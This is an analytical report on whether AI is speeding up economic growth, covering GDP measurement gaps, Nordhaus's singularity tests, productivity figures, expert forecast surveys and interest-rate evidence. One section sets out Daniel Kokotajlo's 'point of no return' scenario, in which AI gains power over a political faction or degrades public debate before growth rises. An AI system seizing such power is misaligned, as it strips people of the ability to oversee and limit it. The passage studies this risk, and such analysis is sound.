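Nordhaus's factor, spread over two centuries, means that official methods understate growth in light output by nearly 4 percentage points a year. If lighting takes 1 percent of spending, correcting the error adds only about 0.04 points to yearly GDP growth. Errors of this kind therefore matter for GDP only if they affect many goods, as Nordhaus suspects they do.

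New goods and free services cause similar problems. Nathan Rothschild, perhaps the richest man in the world, died in 1836 of an infection that a cheap antibiotic would probably cure today, and comparing incomes doesn't capture that difference. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, cites studies that find large gains to households from online shopping and fast internet access. GDP also leaves out most of the benefit of a free chatbot.

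Longer life may be the largest omission from GDP. GDP includes spending on medical care but not the years of life gained from it, and a cheap cure that replaced an expensive treatment could even lower GDP. In a separate study, Nordhaus estimated that the longer lives Americans gained during the twentieth century were worth about as much to them as the measured growth in their other consumption.

A rough calculation shows how that is possible. Suppose 9 in 1,000 people die each year, and society values preventing a death at 10 million dollars, close to the figure American regulators use. A 2 percent fall in death rates is then worth 1,800 dollars per person each year, the same as a 2 percent raise on an income of 90,000 dollars. This probably overstates the gain, because most of the people saved are old and have few years left.

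These omissions understate the gains of the past two centuries, but they don't necessarily hide an acceleration. Statisticians were missing gains from better lamps and new medicines long before computers existed. Growth could have sped up while the measured rate held steady only if the share of growth that statisticians missed had increased.

### How a booming sector fades from the growth rate

A fast-improving sector can fade from measured growth even if statisticians make no errors. National accounts weight each sector's growth by its share of spending, so with two sectors

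growth = s × g₁ + (1 − s) × g₂,

where s is the first sector's share. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, illustrates the effect with an economy that produces information and handicrafts.

Suppose productivity rises by 20 percent a year in information and 1 percent in handicrafts, and information starts with 10 percent of spending. If competition passes these gains on to buyers, information gets about 16 percent cheaper relative to handicrafts each year. The ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts is proportional to their relative price raised to the power 1 − σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between them.

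| Year | Information's share, σ = 0.5 | Growth | Information's share, σ = 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.9% | 10% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 1.9% | 38% | 8.3% |
| 20 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 78% | 15.8% |
| 30 | 0.8% | 1.2% | 95% | 19.1% |

By year 30, information workers produce 237 times as much per hour as they did at the start. If σ is 0.5, growth has still fallen by more than half, because information has become so cheap that people spend almost nothing on it. If σ is 2, growth rises towards 20 percent but never exceeds it, so a change in what people buy can't produce runaway growth by itself.

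Nordhaus compared prices and spending in 89 categories of American consumption since 1929. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed growth in total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology as a group gained share while its prices fell, but he found no consistent pattern among its six categories.

The low growth measured in the σ = 0.5 case is accurate, because handicrafts are what people lack. But it is a poor predictor of what would happen if machines could make handicrafts. If handicraft productivity also began rising by 20 percent a year in year 31, measured growth would jump from 1.2 to 20 percent, and nothing in the previous three decades of falling growth would have indicated the jump.

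### Slow adoption and slow trials

Companies usually have to reorganise before a new technology raises their output. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but American manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, as the economic historian Paul David documented. Rinehart (2026) explains in testimony to the US Senate that factories had been built around large central engines, which drove the machines through belts. Replacing the engine with one big electric motor achieved little. The larger gains came from redesigning the factory so that each machine had its own motor and the machines were arranged in the order of the work.

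Britain's industrial revolution also began slowly. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam contributed almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830. Even perfect national accounts for 1800 would therefore have shown little sign of the change to come. Steam's largest contribution, about 0.4 percentage points a year, came between 1850 and 1870.

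AI may spread faster because companies can start using it without rebuilding anything, but they still have to decide which work to give it and how to check the results. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use AI little or not at all.

For life expectancy, much of the delay comes before a treatment goes on sale. A new drug typically takes around ten years from its first human trial to approval. A trial of a treatment for ageing could take longer, since healthy volunteers die too rarely for a difference in death rates to show quickly.

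After approval, a drug could raise life expectancy quickly. If it halved the risk of dying and a tenth of adults took it in the first year, the average death rate would fall by 5 percent. Assuming the risk of dying rises by 10 percent with each year of age, as in the earlier Gompertz example, life expectancy would increase by half a year, more than twice the usual yearly gain.

A treatment that slows ageing would take longer to show its full effect. If every adult began one that cut the yearly rise in the risk of death from 10 to 5 percent, life expectancy would rise by about half a year per calendar year, twice the slope of Oeppen and Vaupel's record line. If it worked only for people who started by age 30, the oldest people it helped would be 60 after three decades. Few people in rich countries die before 60, so life expectancy would by then be only a little over a year higher, even though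 people taking the treatment could expect to live to about 115.

### Could the decisive events come first?

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the most important events could be over before GDP growth rises. He is concerned with a "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI could cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but the two might require different capabilities and come after different delays. Anyone who expects them to happen at the same time has to explain why the capabilities and delays should match.

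Kokotajlo describes several ways the point of no return could come before AI transforms the economy. Transforming the economy takes AI that is cheaper than the workers it replaces, and then years of designing products and building factories. Gaining power over a political faction might take only one system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Rival governments might keep their best AI secret instead of selling its services. Persuasive AI might damage public debate so badly that society could no longer deal with the risks.

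He cites European colonisation as a precedent. By his account, European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas by 1700, but growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850.

One reader objected that world output does not show what happened in the leading countries. Britain's population grew by 0.14 percent a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39 percent from 1500 to 1700, while world population grew by 0.09 and 0.18 percent. Someone watching Britain could therefore have noticed a change long before 1850. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure, and that the precedent supports his argument less than he had thought. Disease also accounted for much of the conquest of the Americas, which further weakens the comparison with a new technology.

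A more general objection is that an AI able to outmanoeuvre governments could presumably also do a great deal of paid work, and so could the slightly weaker systems before it. Companies would be eager to sell those weaker systems, which should raise growth before any AI could outmanoeuvre governments. Kokotajlo answers that research may move faster than adoption, so laboratories may already have built several better generations of AI while businesses are still installing one.

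It seems possible that a point of no return could come while GDP growth is still steady, especially if AI speeds up AI research, though Kokotajlo doesn't claim that this is certain. His argument is a good reason not to be reassured by steady growth, but it isn't evidence that such a point is near, because steady growth is just as compatible with AI remaining an ordinary technology. Direct tests of what AI can do are more informative than GDP about how near it is. Kokotajlo also considers the share prices of AI companies a better indicator than GDP, though not a great one.

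### AI spending in the national accounts

World output grew by about 3 percent in 2026, while AI capabilities advanced rapidly. Carollo and colleagues report that models are improving steadily, and by some measures at an accelerating pace. They cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year, and the recent "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

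So far, AI has affected GDP mainly through spending on data centres. GDP can be calculated as

consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports.

If an American company buys a server from Mexico for a million dollars, investment and imports both rise by a million, and American GDP doesn't change.

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) applies this correction to the first three quarters of 2025. Technology investment appeared to add more than 1 percentage point to growth in the first quarter, but only about 0.3 points after subtracting imports. It added 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. This averaged about a fifth of American growth, so claims that AI investment drove nearly all of it were wrong.

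Data centres also add to GDP when their owners sell computing and AI services. A household's chatbot subscription counts as consumption, but a company's is an intermediate input, like the bakery's flour, and increases GDP only if the company produces more as a result. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that a rack of AI chips costs about 4.5 million dollars to install and rents for 6.6 to 10.1 million a year. If households, governments and foreign customers buy most of these services, the sales could soon add as much to GDP as the investment has. But nobody has good data on how much these buyers purchase, and large customers often pay less than the published prices.

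Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, also finds a small effect, using the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. Furman assumes that three quarters of this excess went on imports and estimates that the boom raised GDP by about 0.3 percent. The estimate rises to 0.6 percent when it includes the effect of higher share prices, which encouraged people to spend more. Averaged over the period since the boom began in mid-2024, that is about a quarter of a percentage point of growth a year.

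The true effect could be larger. Furman, in *What If?*, cautions that the model tends to show small responses, partly because its estimates come from calmer times. The buildout may also continue for years. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection that spending on it will average 3.63 percent of American GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, more than in past railway or telecommunications booms.

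The effect on demand lasts only as long as the spending does. If the data-centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, Furman's simulation implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year. Higher productivity would last longer, but Furman calls the signs of it "debatable and not large".

### The latest productivity figures

Productivity growth in the United States has picked up since 2019, but only to its long-run average. The figures below, for output per hour in businesses outside farming, come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published in December.

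| Period | Yearly growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026, at a yearly rate | 4.9% |

The last figure is the highest since 2020, but one quarter is weak evidence. The preliminary estimate for that quarter was 3.6 percent. The improvement over the years before 2019 is more reliable, though Carollo and colleagues think its causes mostly predate generative AI.

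Economists disagree even about how fast productivity grew in 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, put it at roughly 2.7 percent. He thinks companies are moving from investing in reorganising around AI to a "harvest phase" in which the benefits appear. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article reprinted in The Nightly, estimates that productivity grew by only about 1.9 percent.

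In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares the recent pickup in US productivity with two earlier ones. From 1995 to 2000, output growth rose to about 5 percent a year. After the 2009 recession, productivity rose mainly because employers cut hours. The think tank argues that recent growth looks more like the second case. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output rose by 2.6 percent and hours by 0.2 percent, unlike in the late 1990s. However, automation would also hold down hours, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect from AI.

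Random variation makes small effects hard to detect. Suppose yearly productivity growth typically differs from its average by 1.5 percentage points. If AI raises growth by 1 point, it takes about nine years of data for the increase to equal two standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. If AI raises growth by 10 points, one year is enough. Current figures therefore rule out that a boom of the size Amodei or Aschenbrenner describes has already begun, but they don't rule out the half-point increase that more cautious economists expect.

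### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus looked for signs that might appear before economic growth rises. He defines "singularity" as a point at which advances in computing make growth accelerate without limit, and in practice dates it to when growth passes 20 percent a year.

His model has two inputs, labour and information capital, which includes computers and software. The quality of this capital, A, improves by a constant percentage h each year. If information capital can replace labour easily enough, meaning that σ between them is above 1, it gradually takes over production. Output then approaches

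Y = c × A × K,

where K is the quantity of capital and c is a constant. If people invest a share s of output and capital doesn't wear out, K grows at the rate s × Y/K, which equals s × c × A. Adding the improvement in quality gives

growth of Y = h + s × c × A.

Growth keeps rising because A does. In Nordhaus's simulation, where σ is 1.25 and information capital improves by 10 percent a year, growth becomes explosive only after about 70 years. It passes 20 percent when capital's share of income reaches about 80 percent, so that share would rise for a long time first.

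He tested six signs on American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign | Result | Time until growth passes 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (σ above 1) | Unclear; σ is close to 1 | – |
| Productivity growth is rising | No; it peaked in the 1950s | – |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes | about 100 years |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No | – |
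| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes | more than 100 years |
| Hidden gains from computers appear in other industries | No | – |

The last test checks whether statisticians underestimate progress in computing. If computers improved much faster than the figures show, the industries that use them would show large productivity gains that their measured inputs couldn't explain. Nordhaus found no broad gains of this kind.

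Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates the exercise every month with 12 indicators. In July 2026 the lab rated two as strong evidence of an economic transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw "no decisive evidence" overall. It rated growth in output, total factor productivity and labour productivity as neutral. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets.

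The lab compares each indicator with a range of values simulated around its 2010 level, and counts anything in the top 5 percent as strong evidence. An indicator can therefore earn the highest rating by continuing an old upward trend, as the lab says both of these indicators have. The economy is moving in the direction Nordhaus described, but these ratings don't show that AI has made it move faster.

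The lab also dropped three of Nordhaus's tests, two of them because regular data are hard to get. It dropped the third, the ratio of capital to output, because it is unclear which way a transformation would move it. Companies may build many data centres before output responds, which would raise the ratio. But if machines could eventually do the work without people, each unit of capital would produce more and the ratio would fall. Nordhaus's negative result on that test is therefore weak evidence.

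Capital's share has continued to rise since Nordhaus's study. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that workers received 52.7 percent of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since its records began in 1947. If capital receives the remaining 47.3 percent and its share rises by 0.47 percentage points a year, the trend Nordhaus extrapolated, it will reach 80 percent in about 70 years.

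Some of the recent fall in labour's share may be due to tariffs. The official measure counts customs duties as part of output, so higher duties reduce labour's share even if companies divide their own income as before. The data firm Haver Analytics removes such taxes and finds that the dramatic decline many people expect from AI had not happened by early 2026. Nordhaus's projection assumes that capital's share keeps rising at its past pace. Rapid automation would break that trend, perhaps before it affected GDP growth much.

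## What do economists and forecasters infer from the record?

Most economists infer from the record that growth will stay fairly close to its present rate even if AI advances quickly. In a survey published in March 2026, the median economist expected American output to grow by 2.5 percent a year, or by 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. Some forecasters who follow AI closely expect it to match the best human experts in every field within a few years. Real interest rates, which should rise if investors expect a boom or a catastrophe, are the highest in many years, but there are more ordinary explanations.

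### Three ways to count

An outside view estimates how likely an event is from how often similar events have happened. Here the event is another break in growth within 25 years, comparable to the ones that farming and industry brought. The estimate depends on the period chosen and on what counts as one unit of history.

The last 150 years contain no such break. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician, turns a record like this into a probability. It treats every possible yearly chance as equally plausible at the start, then lowers the estimate with each uneventful year. After n years without a break, the chance of at least one in the next m years is

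m / (n + m + 1).

With n at 150 and m at 25, the probability is 25/176, or about 14 percent. The rule requires no theory of why growth changes, but its starting assumption is strange, since it gives even odds of a break in the first year. Another standard assumption, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on yearly chances close to zero and lowers the probability to about 7 percent. The result also depends on the start date, since counting from just after the Industrial Revolution excludes the last break by design.

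The longer record has two breaks in about 10,000 years, or 0.0002 a year, which implies a 0.5 percent chance of a break over 25 years. This calculation assumes that a break was as likely in 5000 BCE, when there were perhaps 5 million people, as it is now with more than 8 billion. If more people produce more inventions, as in Kremer's model, a break should be far more likely in a modern year than in an ancient one.

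Counting in doublings of output is one way to allow for that. In Roodman's series, extended to the present, world output has doubled about 15.7 times since 10,000 BCE. At 3.1 percent growth, the next 25 years would add 1.1 doublings. Two breaks in 15.7 doublings is 0.127 per doubling, so the chance of another is

1 − e^(−0.127 × 1.1) = 13 percent.

| Comparison | Breaks so far | Chance within 25 years |
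|---|---|---|
| Last 150 years (Laplace's rule) | 0 | 14% |
| Last 10,000 years, counted in years | 2 | 0.5% |
| Since 10,000 BCE, counted in doublings | 2 | 13% |

Changing the unit to doublings of output makes little difference for the modern record, because output has grown at broadly similar rates throughout that period. For the long record, the change raises the estimate 26-fold. But a doubling is not obviously the right unit either, because the calculation gives the first doubling, which took more than five thousand years, the same chance of producing a break as the latest, which took about twenty.

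The 13 percent estimate is also uncertain because it rests on only two breaks. The true rate of breaks in this period could easily have been several times higher or lower, and the usual 95 percent range around the estimate runs from 2 to 40 percent. A forecaster who thinks growth follows a pattern of acceleration, as in Roodman's curve, would give a higher estimate still.

None of these calculations uses any information about AI, so they are only starting points, but they greatly affect the forecast. If someone judges recent progress in AI to be ten times as likely in a world about to see a break as in one that isn't, that evidence raises a 14 percent chance of a break to 62 percent, but a 0.5 percent chance to only 5 percent. Two people who agree about AI can therefore still disagree about the forecast because one starts counting years in 1876 and the other starts with the first farms.

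### Is science slowing down?

Economists also use the record to ask whether the scientific progress behind growth is speeding up or slowing down. Nobody can measure this progress directly, and the indirect measures are imperfect. GDP growth also depends on population and investment, productivity figures miss many improvements, and life expectancy reflects diet and smoking as well as medicine. In 2019 the economist Tyler Cowen and the policy researcher Ben Southwood therefore considered these measures together, along with others such as patents, crop yields and computer chips, and concluded that progress had slowed. Because the measures are partly independent, a shared decline is harder to dismiss as an error in any one of them.

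The approach is sensible, but the measures overlap, so they provide less independent evidence than a count of them would imply. Growth in total factor productivity is a component of GDP growth, so a decline in both is partly the same decline counted twice. Life expectancy is even weaker evidence, because its gains shrink once nearly everyone dies in old age, even if medicine keeps advancing at the same pace. The strongest evidence is the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured.

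This supports a low forecast for growth without AI. Its implications for AI depend on why progress slowed. If it slowed mainly because hard problems need more skilled researchers than there are, AI that does research would help directly. If it slowed because of clinical trials, regulation and slow adoption, such AI would help much less. Cowen and Southwood thought that a new general-purpose technology might be needed to restart growth, so one can accept their account of the past and still expect AI to change the trend.

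### The survey by Karger and colleagues

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what experts expect. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts received $100 an hour.

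Respondents first gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability by the end of 2030.

- In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and does half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it does almost all such jobs that take five days, robotic laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robots wash dishes as fast as people.
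- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

A capability counts only if AI performs the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. But the scenarios describe only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge for themselves how widely people would use it.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13 percent, and the public gave it 18 percent. The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly growth in American GDP, with the two groups of AI specialists combined.

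| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29 if AI progress is rapid | 2045–49 | 2045–49 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

These forecasts are modest for the AI debate but optimistic compared with official forecasts. Karger and colleagues collected nine other forecasts for 2025–29. Eight are between 1.9 and 2.1 percent, and the ninth, from the White House budget office, is 2.8 percent. The two available forecasts for the late 2040s are 1.3 and 1.6 percent.

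The figures for the late 2040s are more informative about rapid progress than those for 2025–29. The rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, so most of 2025–29 would pass before such systems existed.

Karger and colleagues point out that growth of 3.5 percent has precedents. American output grew by about 4.1 percent a year from 1951 to 1973. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, notes that the last ten-year period with growth above 3.5 percent was 1992–2001. But the population grew faster then. If it grows by 0.5 percent a year in the 2040s, the economists' rapid scenario implies that output per person would grow by about 3 percent a year, compared with 2.5 percent in 1950–73. If sustained for decades, that would be the fastest growth in output per person over any long period since 1870.

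In the rapid scenario, the economists expect the American economy to be 25 percent larger by 2050 than in their main forecast. They also expect 55 percent of adults to be working or looking for work by then, down from 62.6 percent in early 2025. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

### Why the economists expect so little

Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption to explain their forecasts. They noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Some added that industries where people remain a bottleneck would hold back the rest. Others expected trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and lower immigration to partly offset AI's contribution. Power stations, chip factories and data centres take years to build, which limits how fast anyone can put new AI systems to work.

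Several economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. They are right about the record, but this is their weakest reason, because no developed economy has had machines that could do most of its work either. The point about construction times is stronger because it would still apply to an economy with such machines, at least for a while.

Respondents mentioned war, social collapse and even human extinction as reasons growth could be low without AI being disappointing. Others thought that large numbers of people might leave work. The 20% of respondents with the highest forecasts for 2030 expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh all these problems. A few of them questioned whether American GDP would still be a useful measure, or whether it would include production in space.

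If AI progress is rapid, the economists' typical 80 percent range for growth in the late 2040s is 1 to 7 percent, which excludes explosive growth and leaves a 10 percent chance of anything above 7 percent. Multiplying that by the 14 percent chance of rapid progress gives about a 1.4 percent chance of growth above 7 percent through this route. Laplace's rule gave a 14 percent chance of a much larger change. The economists therefore either treat the past century as far stronger evidence than the rule implies or give great weight to adoption lags and bottlenecks. Their written reasons suggest that it is mostly the lags and bottlenecks.

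### Disagreement about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic impact mainly because they disagree about how quickly AI will improve. Karger and colleagues later split the variation in the economists' forecasts into parts and reached the opposite conclusion.

Economists' growth forecasts can differ because they give the rapid scenario different probabilities, or because they expect different growth within the same scenario. Each economist is also unsure of the outcome, which adds variation even when they agree. To calculate how much each source contributes to the total variance, Karger and colleagues merged the slow and moderate scenarios and fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers.

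| Source of variation in forecasts for 2025–29 | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Individual uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Individual uncertainty about which scenario occurs | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario occurs | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's economic effects creates a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points in the economists' expected growth rates, compared with less than 0.1 points from disagreement about AI progress. The results for the late 2040s are similar.

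The finding is right for these economists, but largely because they agree that rapid progress would have a small effect. Their answers imply that it would add only about one percentage point to growth, so disagreement about its probability can't change their forecasts much. If they all thought it would add 20 points, the same spread of probabilities would move their forecasts by around 2 points and could easily be the largest source of disagreement. The result is therefore weak evidence about the wider dispute Cunningham had in mind, between economists and people who expect explosive growth.

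It also means that faster AI progress alone would not change these economists' forecast much. If they raised the probability of the rapid scenario from 14 to 50 percent and kept everything else the same, their forecast would rise by only about 0.35 percentage points, to just under 3 percent. Karger and colleagues report a similar result from a separate panel in February 2026, whose members thought rapid progress was more likely but forecast nearly the same economic outcomes.

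### Problems with the scenarios and the sample

Each scenario combines programming, research, creative work and robotics, though these could progress at very different rates. Two economists who imagine the rapid scenario may therefore picture different AI systems, and the calculation would then count a disagreement about AI as one about economics. Karger and colleagues accept this but think the effect is small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

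The top category also has no upper limit, so it includes both AI that barely exceeds the threshold and AI far beyond it. The most extreme views in the industry may concern AI far beyond the threshold. Experts could forecast growth above 10 percent, but the pooled distributions are cut off there, and the AI experts' distributions reach that limit in the rapid scenario. The cutoff does not affect the medians, but it makes the published spread understate how much growth some experts thought possible.

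*Groupthink*, a linguist's blog post drafted with help from AI systems, makes the opposite complaint, that all three scenarios are too optimistic. It argues that literature reviews at the level of a graduate student by 2030 would be moderate progress rather than slow. That objection looks weak now, since AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics within months of the survey. The post's criticism of the public's answers is stronger. Some questions asked people to predict the median opinion of an imagined panel of experts, a demanding task for respondents paid 30 dollars for the whole survey.

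The economists in the sample are less eminent than the Forecasting Research Institute's label "leading economists" suggests. Sixty-three percent had never published in one of the discipline's five top journals, and only two came from the list of well-known economists that the survey targeted. Participants were younger and more often European than the people invited. Karger and colleagues corrected for experience and continent, which had little effect on the results, but they couldn't correct for whatever made people willing to spend eight hours on the subject. They contacted 4,866 experts in all, and about 3 percent finished the survey.

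Respondents may also have stayed too close to the historical data displayed prominently next to the survey questions, as Karger and colleagues suggest. That would make the survey a weaker guide to what experts infer from the record, since seeing forty years of growth near 2.5 percent encourages people to forecast growth near that rate. Respondents might have answered differently if the chart had begun in 10,000 BCE.

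### Forecasters who expect a break

People who expect a break soon mostly argue from the record of AI itself. Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI, writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November he thought that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected it to then match the best experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027.

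Patel's main evidence is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He expects similar progress in AI research because it rewards the same strengths. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that AI systems prove theorems much better than they pose deep questions or open new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want methods that measurably improve a model and don't need a theory of why they work.

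Patel also thinks the acceleration has begun. He cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that Anthropic was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of its own use of AI. Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February.

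This is an inside view, and three years of rapid progress in AI seem more informative than 150 years of GDP data about how fast AI will improve. The inference from AI capabilities to economic growth is weaker. An economist in the survey could accept Patel's whole timetable and still forecast 3.5 percent growth, because that was the median forecast if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. The economists' reasons concern what happens after AI reaches that level, while Patel's evidence bears on whether it will.

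Ege Erdil, co-author of one of the main papers on explosive growth, expects advanced AI to arrive later than Daniel Kokotajlo does. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises their conversation of 27 November. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, whereas Erdil expects that year's AI to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

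Erdil takes economic history more seriously as a guide to AI than Patel or Kokotajlo seems to. In the 2025 podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu discuss the view that growth in the Industrial Revolution came from a combination of changes in agriculture, transport, law, finance and cities at around the same time, not just from more horsepower. On this view, very capable AI would be one of many things that have to change before the economy transforms. The comparison supports a later transformation but not a smaller one, since the Industrial Revolution eventually raised growth many times over.

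Even Erdil's 20 percent is far above any base rate, since Laplace's rule gives only a 1.3 percent chance of a break in growth within two years. Superhuman AI could exist for years before output responded, so these are probabilities of different events. But the gap shows that Erdil and Kokotajlo base little of their forecasts on how often growth has broken in the past. Patel reports that they didn't regard their disagreement as very large, and that both think society needs a plan for either case.

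### The interest-rate test

Surveys record what people say, while prices reflect what investors do with their money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors who expected transformative AI would demand much higher real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In a standard model,

r = ρ + θ × g.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, g is the expected growth of their consumption, and θ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1 percent, θ is 1 and g is 1.5 percent, then r is 2.5 percent. If people were certain of 30 percent growth, r would be 31 percent. People who expect to be much richer soon would rather borrow than save, so rates must rise until enough people are willing to lend.

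Expecting a catastrophe would have the same effect, because people who doubt that they will be alive to collect a loan want more interest for making it. The argument applies whether investors expect AI to bring riches or extinction. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) adds that such beliefs should affect the prices of assets with no direct connection to AI, including US Treasury bonds.

Investors are never certain, however, and that makes the expected effect much smaller. Suppose an investor thinks there is a probability p that, by the time a bond pays out in T years, people will be either dead or so rich that the money hardly matters. The bond is then worth only 1 − p times as much as before. Spread over its life, the lower price raises the yearly yield by

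−ln(1 − p) / T.

| Probability before the bond pays out | Rise in 30-year yield (points) | Rise in 10-year yield (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| 80% | 5.4 | 16 |

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first proposed the test in an online post, where they observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

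Real interest rates are no longer low. The real yield on 30-year Treasury bonds was around 3 percent in August 2026, close to an 18-year high (Robertson, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026). The 10-year real yield reached 2.92 percent on 16 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*, 2026).

The chance of a boom or catastrophe implied by a 3 percent yield depends on what the yield would be without AI, which nobody knows exactly. If the normal 30-year yield is 2.5 percent, the extra half point corresponds to a 14 percent chance within 30 years. If it is 2 percent, the chance is 26 percent, and if it is 3 percent, there is no extra yield to attribute to AI. The test can't determine which of these is right, but it can rule out that investors hold more confident beliefs. Investors who thought an explosive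 boom or a catastrophe within ten years was 80 percent likely would demand a 10-year real yield of well over 15 percent.

### Other reasons for high yields

Most analysts attribute the rise in interest rates to borrowing. Robertson reports that technology companies including Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost 220 billion dollars of bonds by mid-August, more than double the total for all of 2025. The American government was running a deficit of about 6 percent of GDP, and central banks had stopped buying bonds. If lenders demand higher rates because there are so many bonds to buy, the rates are weak evidence about expected growth. Heavy borrowing by AI companies suggests that they expect large profits, but it is not evidence that other people expect to be rich.

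*AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026) reports that strategists at the Dutch bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly because investors expect faster growth. They attribute the rest mainly to inflation and deficits. If 30-year yields had risen by 1.5 percentage points, AI's share would be 0.3 points, which corresponds to a chance of about 9 percent by the formula above. It could also reflect a widespread belief that AI will raise ordinary growth by a few tenths of a point, which seems more likely.

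Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, attributes the upward pressure on yields almost entirely to the budget deficit. His data on American saving and investment show that government borrowing is large by historical standards, while corporate borrowing is far below its level in the technology bubble of the early 2000s. If AI had been pushing yields up, they should have dropped in early November, when AI shares fell on worries about tighter rules for data centres. He reports in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026) that yields hardly moved.

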